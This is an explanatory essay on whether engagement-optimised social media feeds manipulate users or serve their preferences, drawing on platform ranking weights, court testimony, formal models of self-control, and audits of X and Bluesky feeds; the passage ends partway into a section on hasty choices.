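# Engagement-optimised platform design: does it manipulate preferences or serve what users want?

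## How platforms optimise for engagement, and what "what users want" can mean

Social media, video and news platforms hold far more material than any user could look at, so they use software called recommender systems to select and order what each person sees. On most large platforms, these systems favour items with a high predicted chance of engagement, which means measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, watch time and return visits. Engagement optimisation is the practice of choosing content and interface features because staff predict or have measured that they raise engagement. Companies funded by advertising have a reason to do this, since heavier use gives them more advertising to sell. Defenders hold that people click on and come back to what they want. Critics answer that the practice weakens self-control, alters tastes or amounts to manipulation. They disagree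 partly about facts and partly because they use the word "want" in different senses.

### The ranking pipeline

Companies keep many details of their recommender systems secret, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a common four-stage design, pieced together from company blog posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents.

Automated moderation filters first remove posts that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them so that a later stage can rank them lower. Candidate selection then cuts the remaining items, possibly millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. On a service built around following people, the candidates are mostly new posts from followed accounts. Elsewhere, a smaller version of the main prediction model, which needs less computing power, picks them. The system then scores each candidate and sorts the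 list by score. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, because sorting by individual scores alone could easily fill it with posts about a single dispute. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, penalises successive posts from the same account.

Engagement enters mainly at the scoring stage. A machine-learning model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to like, comment on or share this post, and how long the user will look at it (the "dwell time"). A formula multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. Thorburn and colleagues give a simplified version, which the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reprints:

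Score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P stands for "probability of". The weights are illustrative and describe no particular platform. Suppose a user might see either a friend's holiday photo or an angry political post. For the photo, the model estimates a 0.30 chance of a like, 0.05 of a comment and 0.01 of a share, with an expected dwell time of 0.2 in the formula's units. For the political post, the estimates in the same order are 0.10, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.5. Without penalties, the scores are as follows.

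| Post | Likes | Comments | Shares | Dwell time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.35 |
| Angry political post | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 3.20 |

The user is three times as likely to like the photo, but it still scores far lower. Dwell time accounts for 1.2 points of the 1.85-point gap. The score doesn't take into account why someone lingers or replies, so an angry comment adds as much as a delighted one.

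The penalties can reverse the order. If a classifier gives the political post a 0.2 chance of being clickbait, the post loses 2 points and drops to 1.2, below the photo. Because of penalties like these, Thorburn and colleagues write that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". The penalties don't necessarily reduce usage, though. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, reports that Facebook demotes several kinds of bait that attract clicks but disappoint people, and that in most cases its experiments confirmed that the demotion made users more likely to keep coming back.

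### What X has disclosed

X, formerly Twitter, made the fullest recent disclosure on 13 August 2026, when it published the working code of its "For You" feed, including the real weights. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that code, the model makes about sixty predictions for each post. They cover likes, replies, reposts, quotes, direct messages, copied links, profile visits, video views and new follows. They also cover whether the viewer will mark the post "not interested", mute or block its author, or report it. The model also estimates how many seconds the viewer will spend on the post. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, scores them, keeps 50 and shows 35.

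X has kept changing the weights. The August weights in the table come from *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release. The December weights come from a commentator's reading of the latest public code (Mick, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*).

| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
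| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

X's ranking weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will act on a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already collected. In August, many people concluded from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes, until X's developers added a note to the code. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so its weight has to be very large to affect the score. Changes in a single weight over time can also be misleading. The penalty for "not interested" grew by more than a quarter between August and December, but the weight on a like grew faster, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight on a like to about 79 times.

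Changing the weights can reorder a feed even when the model's predictions about the user stay the same. Under X's August weights, the photo scores 0.45 and the political post 1.30, if a comment is treated as a reply (weight 5), a share is treated as a direct message, and dwell time is left out. But X adds 15 to the reply weight when the viewer and the author follow each other, which raises the friend's photo to 1.20. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. If a stranger wrote the political post, its score falls to about 0.98 and the photo ranks first.

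Dwell time counts for much less on X than in the illustrative formula. In August, each predicted second added 0.004 to the score, so just over two minutes added as much as a like predicted with certainty. That may change. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that Musk said in October that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading. By December, according to Mick, the formula included a score for finishing a video, but its weight was still zero.

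People who post also respond to the ranking weights. If replies increase a post's reach, some people will write posts just to attract replies. X now labels such posts. The label is meant to cancel the ranking points they get from replies, although Mick could not confirm from the public code that the final switch for this was on.

### A/B tests decide what ships

Published weights don't show why a company chose those numbers. Companies rely partly on staff judgement, but they usually decide by A/B test. The company gives a random share of users a changed version of the product, say one in which comments weigh 4 instead of 3, and leaves everyone else with the existing one. Because users are assigned at random, any later difference in behaviour too large to be due to chance is the effect of the change. If the figures the company cares about go up, it gives everyone the new version. Companies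 can test interface features such as autoplay and infinite scroll in the same way.

Cunningham argues that executives care most about long-run retention, usually measured by the number of daily users, and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. When YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising watch time in 2012, clicks fell in the short run but retention rose in the long run, which fits this account. Individual teams still often work to short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) argues more critically that companies reward product teams for quick gains in usage when other signals would better indicate long-term value to users.

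In most experiments, serving one of the two goals also serves the other. These experiments usually compare engagement-ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts from followed accounts first. Cunningham puts the typical long-term advantage of engagement-ranked feeds at 1% to 9% in daily users and 10% or more in time spent. When Meta moved some users to chronological feeds for three months in 2020, their time on Facebook fell by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. Jonathan Stray, one of the three writers who described the pipeline, writes in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that ranking by engagement is good for retention, which is why companies do it, and that it is "not universally bad for users either".

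These results are strong evidence of how users behave, but they don't show why. A user may come back daily out of enjoyment, out of habit, or because everyone else from school is there, and the retention figure is the same in all three cases. Averages also hide differences between users. Mummalaneni (2026), in *Engagement on Social Media*, estimated how individual users of one platform responded to additional engagement and found that most did not significantly change their behaviour, while some spent substantially more time there. A test can therefore show a higher average even if only a minority of users respond. A company that runs many tests and keeps the winning features will accumulate ones that prolong use, even if no employee intended this.

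### Four meanings of "want"

A company that claims to give users what they want may be inferring what they want from what they do. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences. The scoring formula relies almost entirely on them. Cunningham reports that "hard-headed engineers" often defend this approach on principle, arguing that engagement reveals what users prefer and that judging quality on their behalf is paternalistic.

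Stated preference is what people say they want when asked. Platforms collect some of this too. X's code, for example, reserves the twelfth slot in the feed for a survey, when there is one. The "not interested" button falls somewhere between stated and revealed preference, since pressing it is behaviour intended solely to tell the company something.

A reflective preference is what a person wants after considering their own desires and deciding which to endorse. Brown takes the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to scroll, from second-order desires, or desires about desires, such as wanting not to want to scroll. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to keep working as one, but she does not endorse that desire and would rather paint. She may realise this only when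 a colleague asks whether she always pictured herself as a lawyer. A quick survey could easily miss such a preference because the person has not formed it yet.

Finally, "what users want" can loosely mean what makes their lives go better. People can be wrong about that even after careful thought, though philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is and so about how wrong people can be. What people would want on reflection is close to what is good for them if wellbeing consists in getting what one would want on reflection, but the two can differ widely if it consists in pleasure, or in goods such as friendship and health.

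What a user watches, asks for, endorses on reflection and benefits from can all differ in a single evening. Suppose a teacher opens a video app at nine, meaning to stay for twenty minutes, and closes it at eleven. She spends most of the two hours watching strangers quarrel in car parks. When a survey appears halfway through, she asks for more cooking videos. If a friend asked her the next morning which of her desires she stands by, she would say that she wants to keep up with her town council and wishes the quarrels didn't attract her. The clip that does her the most good is a silly one of a goat. She sends it to her brother, whom she hasn't spoken to for a month, and he rings her back. A company could build her feed around any of these four kinds of video and say, with some justification, that it was giving her what she wanted.

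### Four charges against platforms

Critics of engagement optimisation often treat four accusations as one. Each needs different evidence, and any one can be true while the other three are false.

One accusation is that platforms misread preferences. Suppose a man pauses on a video of a car crash because it shocks him. The system records a long dwell time and shows him more crashes, which he dislikes. He stays no longer than he meant to, his tastes don't change, and nobody has tricked him, but his feed is worse than it could have been. To support this accusation, a critic has to compare what the system shows users with what they say they want or endorse.

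Exploiting weak self-control is a separate problem, because a platform can do it while understanding its users perfectly. Someone who has loved chess videos for years may get excellent ones, resolve every afternoon to stop at ten, and watch until midnight every night. The company has not misread him, and may even know from its own surveys that he would rather stop. It did not give him his love of chess. If the app says openly that the next video will play and offers a timer, the company need not have manipulated him either, at least on theories that require deception or concealment. The relevant evidence is what people would choose for themselves in advance.

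Preference change means a lasting change in what a person wants. It is easy to confuse with a recommender system gradually learning what the person already liked, since the feed looks the same in both cases. Suppose a woman with no interest in gardening watches a few clips about allotments, then more, and a year later keeps an allotment that she would not give up. The system predicted her interest correctly at each step, she never watched for longer than she had planned, and no one deceived her. Her wants have still changed, and she is glad of it. Proving that feeds change preferences would take measurements before and after and a comparison group, and even then a critic would still have to show that the change was bad.

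Manipulation is about how people are influenced. Writers on the subject generally use the word for influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and is flawed in some way, though they disagree about what the flaw is. For example, an app falsely notifies a user that a close friend has mentioned her. She opens the app, finds nothing and closes it ten seconds later. This is clearly manipulation, even though the company was right that she cares about her friend, she had no lapse of self-control, and her preferences haven't changed. Cases are harder to judge when nobody tells the user anything false.

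## What time spent reveals about what users want

Platform executives answer the charge that engagement optimisation misreads people by arguing that users keep choosing the app over other ways to spend their evenings. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in February 2026 at a Los Angeles trial about whether Instagram and YouTube had addicted a young woman as a child. *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports his "basic assumption" that "if something is valuable, people will use it more". The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. Zuckerberg replied that he was unsure how to answer and did not think the point applied.

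Lanier's question exposed a gap in the reasoning. Zuckerberg assumes that people use a service more if they find it valuable. Meta needs to infer the reverse, that people find a service valuable if they use it more. That inference fails if anything besides value can increase use.

Meta has relied on that inference for years. Lanier showed the court a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg aimed to increase users' time by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). A 2022 document projected that average daily use of Instagram would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg testifies for the first time ever on social media*, by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, reports his reply that Meta now focuses on "utility and value" and that the projections were what the company expected to see if it did good work. He called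 time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*.

A fuller argument for the proxy is that people mostly choose what they value, since nobody makes them open the app and they can leave when it stops being worth their time. When companies test engagement-ranked feeds against chronological ones, people with the ranked feeds still come back more often months later, when a passing thrill should have worn off. On this argument, engagement must therefore track value, at least roughly. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made a commercial version of the argument when he told the jury that decisions that bring in profit but harm people's wellbeing are bad for the company in the long run.

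### Where people go when they leave

Users move between apps. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that Meta has no monopoly, relying heavily on what people did when an app became unavailable. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram than on earlier weekends, depending on the measure, and teenagers doubled their time there. After India banned TikTok, Indians spent about twice as much time on Instagram as they would have without the ban, according to a statistical estimate, and 60% more on Facebook.

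The people who switched apps during the outages swapped one endless supply of recommended video for another. Americans spend most of their Instagram time on Reels, short videos from strangers, and the court found YouTube's equivalent virtually identical. Friends' posts take up only 7% of Americans' time on Instagram and 17% on Facebook. The outages are good evidence that users are not locked in to any single company, but they don't show whether someone who wants to watch less video can do so, which was not at issue in the antitrust case. Some people also stay on a platform mainly because their friends are there.

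Evidence in the same judgment suggests that time spent may respond only weakly to quality. Facebook users given a version without ads used it just 7% more. The judge inferred that ads barely affect what users do. Perhaps people hardly mind ads, but if they do, removing them was a large improvement that barely raised time spent, Meta's proxy for value. The judge also gave little weight to what people say about Meta. Users' opinion of the company had fallen, but the judge blamed increasingly negative news coverage and held that the decline did not necessarily show the apps were getting worse, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*.

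### What retention adds

Retention is stronger evidence of what users want than session length. Cunningham defines an item's "retentiveness" as the effect that seeing it has on how often a user returns in the long run. Nobody can observe this for a single post, but an experiment can compare groups of posts. If people shown the highest-engagement posts return more often than people shown an unranked selection, Cunningham argues, high-engagement posts must be more retentive than average. Netflix researchers reported in 2015 that changes which increase viewing time tend to keep subscribers. Cunningham adds that experiments probably understate the benefit, because one person's comments and shares make the platform more attractive to other users, including those outside the test group.

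The positive relationship between engagement and retention holds only on average, and a feed sorted by date is easy to beat. Cunningham finds that the most engaging posts are often low in quality, which helps explain why Facebook's demotion of bait tends to improve retention. Engagement and quality can therefore both be positively related to retention even though they are negatively related to each other. Engagement measures immediate appeal, and Cunningham compares ranking by it to selling apples by their looks alone, which would leave shoppers with beautiful but bland apples.

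Publishers can produce the same pattern on purpose. Suppose honest publishers pick their most clickable headline from the true ones, while dishonest publishers pick from every headline they can invent. The most clickable headlines will then include an unusually large share of false ones. Readers learn to discount headlines that sound too good, but an astonishing headline is sometimes true, so they keep clicking on some false ones. A feed that considered truth as well as clicks would serve them better, even if ranking by clicks alone already beats a random feed.

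Treating retention as a measure of value also leads to awkward conclusions. Companies often find that they lose users when they demote nudity, abuse or hyper-partisan politics, and most demote them anyway. Anyone who defends the measure must either accept that the abuse was good for the people who saw it or concede that people sometimes return for things that do them no good.

### A user in two minds

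In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model in which people freely return to a platform, stay a long time and get almost nothing out of it. They divide each user into two decision-makers, system 1 and system 2. System 1 is impulsive. If an item appeals to it, the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. System 2 looks ahead. It decides whether to open the app, and it takes over again whenever an item doesn't appeal to system 1.

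Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still has something to gain from the next one.
- p is the probability that an item grips system 1, so that the user carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

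A visit has two phases. In the first, the user still wants to be there. She has a 1 − q chance of being finished after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as a die takes six throws on average to produce a six. Each item brings her v and costs her W. In the second phase she has had enough, but with probability p each item pulls her into another. That adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, each of which costs her W and brings her nothing. Adding the phases together gives:

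Expected value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, system 2 foresees the loss and she does not open the app.

Suppose that W is 1 and v is 1.5, and compare two feeds.

| | Moreish feed | Absorbing feed |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.8 | 0 |
| q | 0.9 | 13/14 |
| Wanted items | 10 | 14 |
| Unwanted items | 4 | 0 |
| Session length | 14 | 14 |
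| Value of the visit | 1 | 7 |

Sessions average 14 items on both feeds, but a visit to one is worth seven times as much to the user as a visit to the other. On the moreish feed, she gains 5 from the ten items she wanted and then loses 4 on the rest. The company cannot tell from average session length which feed it is running.

### Why a user suddenly quits

Suppose the company keeps adjusting the feed in ways that happen to raise only p. With q at 0.9 and the other values as before, the results look like this.

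| p | Session length | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | No visit |

Every increase in p up to 5/6 passes an A/B test on session length but makes the user worse off. Just beyond 5/6, she would lose more from a visit than she gained, so she stops coming and her engagement falls from 15 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result that when only p varies, the value that maximises session length leaves the user with a gain of exactly zero. They connect this to people, often among the heaviest users, who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

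A platform can misjudge what users want without being greedy. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a company that wants only to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away. A volunteer who wrote a browser extension to re-rank the feed for users' benefit would make the same mistake if the extension learned only from clicks. Zuckerberg could therefore be sincere about "utility and value" and still run a feed that wastes people's time.

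But moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping videos are often better. Suppose that v rises with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 1.9 as p approaches 1. The user then does best at p = 0.5, where a session lasts 11 items and is worth 6, compared with 5 on a feed with no pull. Up to that point, the company helps her by increasing engagement. If it keeps raising p until engagement peaks, at a p of about 0.9, her session lasts between 18 and 19 items and she again gains nothing.

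Engagement can also be misleading when the user has perfect self-control. Suppose someone wants to fix a tap and can watch either of two series of plumbing videos, both with a p of zero. The short series has a v of 3 and a q of 0.5, so she watches two items and ends up 4 better off. The padded series has a v of 1.2 and a q of 0.9, so she takes ten items to find out what she needs and gains only 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than another available one, it must be either more moreish or padded in this way, with lower value per item and a longer stretch before she has had enough.

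Under the same theory, the proxy works when none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is of similar value, because the user then loses little if the platform maximises engagement. If p never exceeds 0.1, every item's average value lies within 0.05 of 1.5, and the best possible session for the user lasts 10 items, she loses at most about 1.2 by getting the most engaging feed, out of a session worth around 5. A service that offers one kind of material of consistent quality might come close to these conditions, but a platform that mixes lectures, gossip and street fights is much less likely to.

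Users can act on impulse even when they pick from a menu, so their choices may not show what they want on reflection. With autoplay switched off, a YouTube viewer has to choose the next video, but each thumbnail is another chance to trigger an impulsive choice. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, a menu of ten has about a 65% chance. A longer menu also gives her more to choose from when she is thinking carefully, so it can leave her better or worse off.

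### Counting who comes back

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company should count its active users as well as measure their sessions. This connects their theory to the platforms' evidence on retention, and the result is more favourable to the platforms than the examples so far.

In the feed with a v of 1.5 and a q of 0.9, the wanted part of a session has a total value of 15. Suppose people differ in W, the value of their time elsewhere. When p is 0, a session takes up the time of 10 items, so anyone whose W is below 1.5 visits. When p is 0.8, it takes up the time of 14 items, and the cut-off drops to about 1.07. People whose time is worth more elsewhere leave, while those who remain stay longer. A company that looked only at session length would see this as a success, and would notice the damage only if it also counted daily users.

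Engagement-ranked feeds raise both figures. If people differ only in W, then for sessions to lengthen while people with better alternatives join, the extra time must bring more value per item than the old cut-off, and therefore more than any existing visitor would have gained by spending that time elsewhere. On these assumptions, engagement-ranked feeds are better for every user than chronological ones, although some other feed might be better still.

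The conclusion is less secure if people also differ in how easily a feed grips them. Suppose a new ranking raises v from 1.5 to 1.6 for everybody, but also raises p from 0 to 0.8 for a susceptible minority. Among people whose W is 1, the gain per visit rises from 5 to 6 for most but falls to 2 for the susceptible, who keep visiting. If the minority is small enough, daily users and average time both go up. Mummalaneni's finding that only a minority of users respond strongly to extra engagement makes such a split plausible, but it does not show that the minority were worse off.

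Retention is also weaker evidence when people don't decide to visit in the way the model assumes. A notification or a link in a group chat can lead someone to a video before she has considered whether she wants to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues treat embedded videos as such a case, in which the user starts watching before system 2 can decide against it.

A company could look for unwanted viewing more directly by inserting breaks. Someone who is still interested will dismiss a prompt to stop, while someone watching only on impulse will often leave. On the moreish feed above, 4 items in every 14 are unwanted, so many people should leave when prompted, whereas nobody should leave the absorbing feed. Autoplay offers a similar test. If switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Someone still has to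 judge what the prompt or autoplay does to users, which can't be determined from the behavioural data alone.

### What the model leaves out

The model proves that long sessions and low value can go together, but not how often they do. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes the stronger claim that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. If so, p is high on many real feeds, but the claim needs evidence from experiments on self-control.

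Some of the simplifications probably make platforms look better than they are. Users in the model have fixed tastes, and scrolling today does not make it harder to stop tomorrow, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction. Users in the model also correctly estimate what a visit will be worth. A real person who underestimates how long she will stay may keep visiting even though it leaves her worse off, long after a user in the model would have quit. Other simplifications could make platforms look either better or worse. For example, each item in the model is independent of the one before, whereas a real feed adapts during the session.

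The most disputable assumption Kleinberg and colleagues make is that system 2 is the true self, so any pleasure that system 1 takes in an item adds nothing to the user's welfare. If the four unwanted items on the moreish feed each gave her enjoyment worth 0.75, and that counted, the visit would be worth 4 instead of 1. Perhaps it should count. Someone who plans an evening of documentaries and spends it laughing at dog videos may have had a lapse of self-control, or may have been too stern when making the plan. Session data can't show which description is right, and neither can the model, because it assumes that the plan reflects what the user really wants.

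### Teaching the algorithm by holding back

Some users know that the system is learning from them and act accordingly. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites an online experiment indicating that users alter their engagement to influence later recommendations. It gives the example of a listener who skips a "guilty pleasure" song she likes because she fears getting too many similar ones. Her skip is a good guide to what she wants from the service, even though it wrongly suggests that she dislikes the song.

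Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much of a burden this kind of teaching places on the user. The model again splits the user in two, but here system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation and system 1 decides how long the engagement lasts. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. The service earns more the longer she listens.

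Suppose she plays ten songs whenever she starts listening to the singer and five whenever she starts listening to calm music. If she accepts every suggestion, the service keeps her listening longer by offering the singer. To change that, she has to turn the singer down more than half the time, so that offering the singer leads to fewer than five songs on average. But she likes the singer, so each refusal means giving up music she would enjoy now for a better feed later.

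Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. Shirali measures this by an "effective horizon", roughly the number of future interactions she takes into account. When enough other listeners prefer the singer for the service to offer those songs by default, she will hold out only if her horizon is longer than

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

where r is the benefit she gets from each kind of music. If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, she has to look more than five interactions ahead. If the singer is worth 9, the figure is ten, although she then has less to gain from changing the feed. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts everything, and the service goes on serving its own interest in long sessions. Where people who share her aims are common enough, she can steer the recommendations without this much foresight.

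A button can make the job easier by letting her show that she doesn't want the singer. If clicking it wastes 1 unit of her effort, the horizon she needs in the same example falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. The click works because she can tell the service what she wants without giving up all the songs she enjoys; she can still accept the singer up to about half the time. Because clicking takes a little effort, she also has no reason to do it for music she wants. X's "not interested" button is roughly this kind of signal.

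Shirali assumes that users know how much each kind of content benefits them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves. The model also leaves out the people who make the content, who might respond to many refusals by producing something more tempting. Real listeners have a harder task than the one in the example because they must learn what is good for them while the service is still estimating what their refusals mean.

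## What users say they want from their feeds

Researchers can ask users about the posts in their feeds instead of inferring what users want from their behaviour. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; final version published in 2025).

Researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked feed while hiding the page from view. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the first ten tweets from each user's chronological feed. Users then answered questions about every tweet, with the two feeds shuffled together. The key question was whether users wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter. Some took part up to four times, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

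Simpler audits only compare the content of the two feeds. If the ranked feed is angrier, a defender of the ranking can argue that users prefer the angrier posts from the accounts they follow and have no other way of asking for them. Having users rate each tweet tests that claim directly.

| Do you want tweets like this? | Yes | Indifferent | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets, engagement-ranked feed | 64.8% | 21.9% | 13.3% |
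| All tweets, chronological feed | 62.6% | 24.0% | 13.4% |
| Political tweets, engagement-ranked feed | 55.7% | 22.4% | 22.0% |
| Political tweets, chronological feed | 59.8% | 24.0% | 16.2% |

Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher overall than those in the date-ordered feed, but rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 SD lower. The SD reflects how much scores vary from person to person, and by a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium. The two feeds contained similar numbers of political tweets, so users must have rated the algorithm's non-political tweets higher than those in the date-ordered feed.

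Both differences are small, and users wanted most of the political tweets that the algorithm picked. But the small overall gain is a problem for the view that engagement measures what people want. Twitter's own experiments found that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform, yet the ranked feed gave them only about two more wanted tweets in every hundred. The chronological feed was a fairly strong alternative, though, because it drew on accounts that users had chosen to follow.

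The feeds differed much more in tone. Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the author's political opponents (0.24 SD). Among political tweets, 62% expressed at least slight anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Readers felt angrier (0.27 SD) but also happier (0.12 SD). They felt worse about the other political side straight after reading, although this doesn't show a lasting change in attitude. The pattern in the tweets was much the same when Milli and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model, judge them instead, so readers' own partisanship probably doesn't explain the pattern.

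Some of the gap may have had little to do with engagement. Tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the engagement-ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer reported at the time that Twitter had artificially boosted Musk's posts, which Musk denied. Chronological feeds are skewed too, because they favour accounts that post constantly. The news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in them and only 14 times in the ranked feeds. In a separate 2023 experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also found that the platform's algorithm demoted traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia (2026).

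### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that followed users' stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point for a "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for a "no", then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets from the two feeds combined, breaking ties at random. In a variant, they took half a point off any tweet that expressed hostility towards its author's political opponents. The first four rows of the table show differences from the chronological feed, measured in standard deviations (SD).

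| | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to author's opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Political tweets attacking the side the reader opposes | 34% | 33% | 17% |

The stated-preference feed was much less angry than Twitter's but slightly angrier than the chronological one. Hostility fell almost entirely because the feed removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The bottom row therefore shows that users had not asked for a more civil feed in general. Partisanship likewise fell almost entirely because the feed removed tweets by the other side.

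Twitter's algorithm doubled the share of right-leaning tweets among the political tweets that left-leaning users saw, from 8% to 16%. Users may therefore have given political tweets in the ranked feed low ratings partly because they disagreed with the people who wrote them. A critic can still say that the platform failed to give users what they asked for, but must then accept that doing so might have shown them a narrower range of opinion.

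The variant with a penalty suggests that the conflict is not inevitable. It halved the share of tweets attacking the reader's opponents without reducing users' approval of the feed. This was possible because users said yes, on average, to about 11 of the roughly 18 different tweets they saw, and the simulated feed held only ten. The half-point penalty affected which wanted tweets were left out, but was too small to rank an unwanted tweet above a wanted one. Because the survey offered only three possible answers, however, it could not detect whether users wanted some of the hostile tweets more than the ones that replaced them.

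The simulated feeds were certain to score well because Milli and colleagues chose the tweets after users had rated them, whereas a real platform has to predict the ratings. The simulation is still useful as an upper limit, and Twitter's ranking achieved only about 6% of the possible improvement over the chronological feed. The pool of tweets was also tiny, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them.

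The audit has other limits. It compared the feeds at single moments, so it could not measure how authors adapt to the algorithm or how the ranked feed affects whom people follow. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and 77% leaned left. They may also have tired during the half-hour questionnaire. The platform has also changed. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, far fewer than X's current code does.

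### Newer audits

Researchers have since found a related mismatch on X, where posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in the "For You" feed than posts that matched them, according to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026). The effect was stronger for Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the algorithmic and followed-accounts feeds of a nationally representative sample of 715 Americans, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Participants also completed an inventory of 19 basic values. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* gives tolerance and dominance as examples.

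In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers say the algorithm shows people these posts because people reply more often to posts they object to, and it gives replies a lot of weight. X's August 2026 weights fit this explanation, since a predicted reply counted ten times as much as a predicted like.

People may want to see posts that conflict with their values. Someone who values tolerance, for example, may want to know what intolerant politicians are saying. The audit is therefore good evidence of which posts X promotes, but weaker evidence than Milli and colleagues' survey of whether users want them. In *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You*, Myers reports that Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, doesn't want feeds to contain only agreeable posts either. Designing a feed to meet that goal is harder than re-ranking X by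 users' own values, which *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) has already tried.

In an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, engagement-based algorithms increased moral outrage and political content over the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election (Northwestern University, 2026). After the election, people on these feeds saw 57.3% more political posts than people on chronological feeds, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*. People had a positive experience of the platform both on the chronological feed and on another that reduced the influence of extreme users, so the extra outrage does not seem to have been necessary to keep them satisfied.

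### Quick choices and careful ones

If people engage with posts they say they don't want, haste may be part of the reason. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) looked at whether people acting in haste unintentionally favour others of their own race, sex or religion, which few people would defend.

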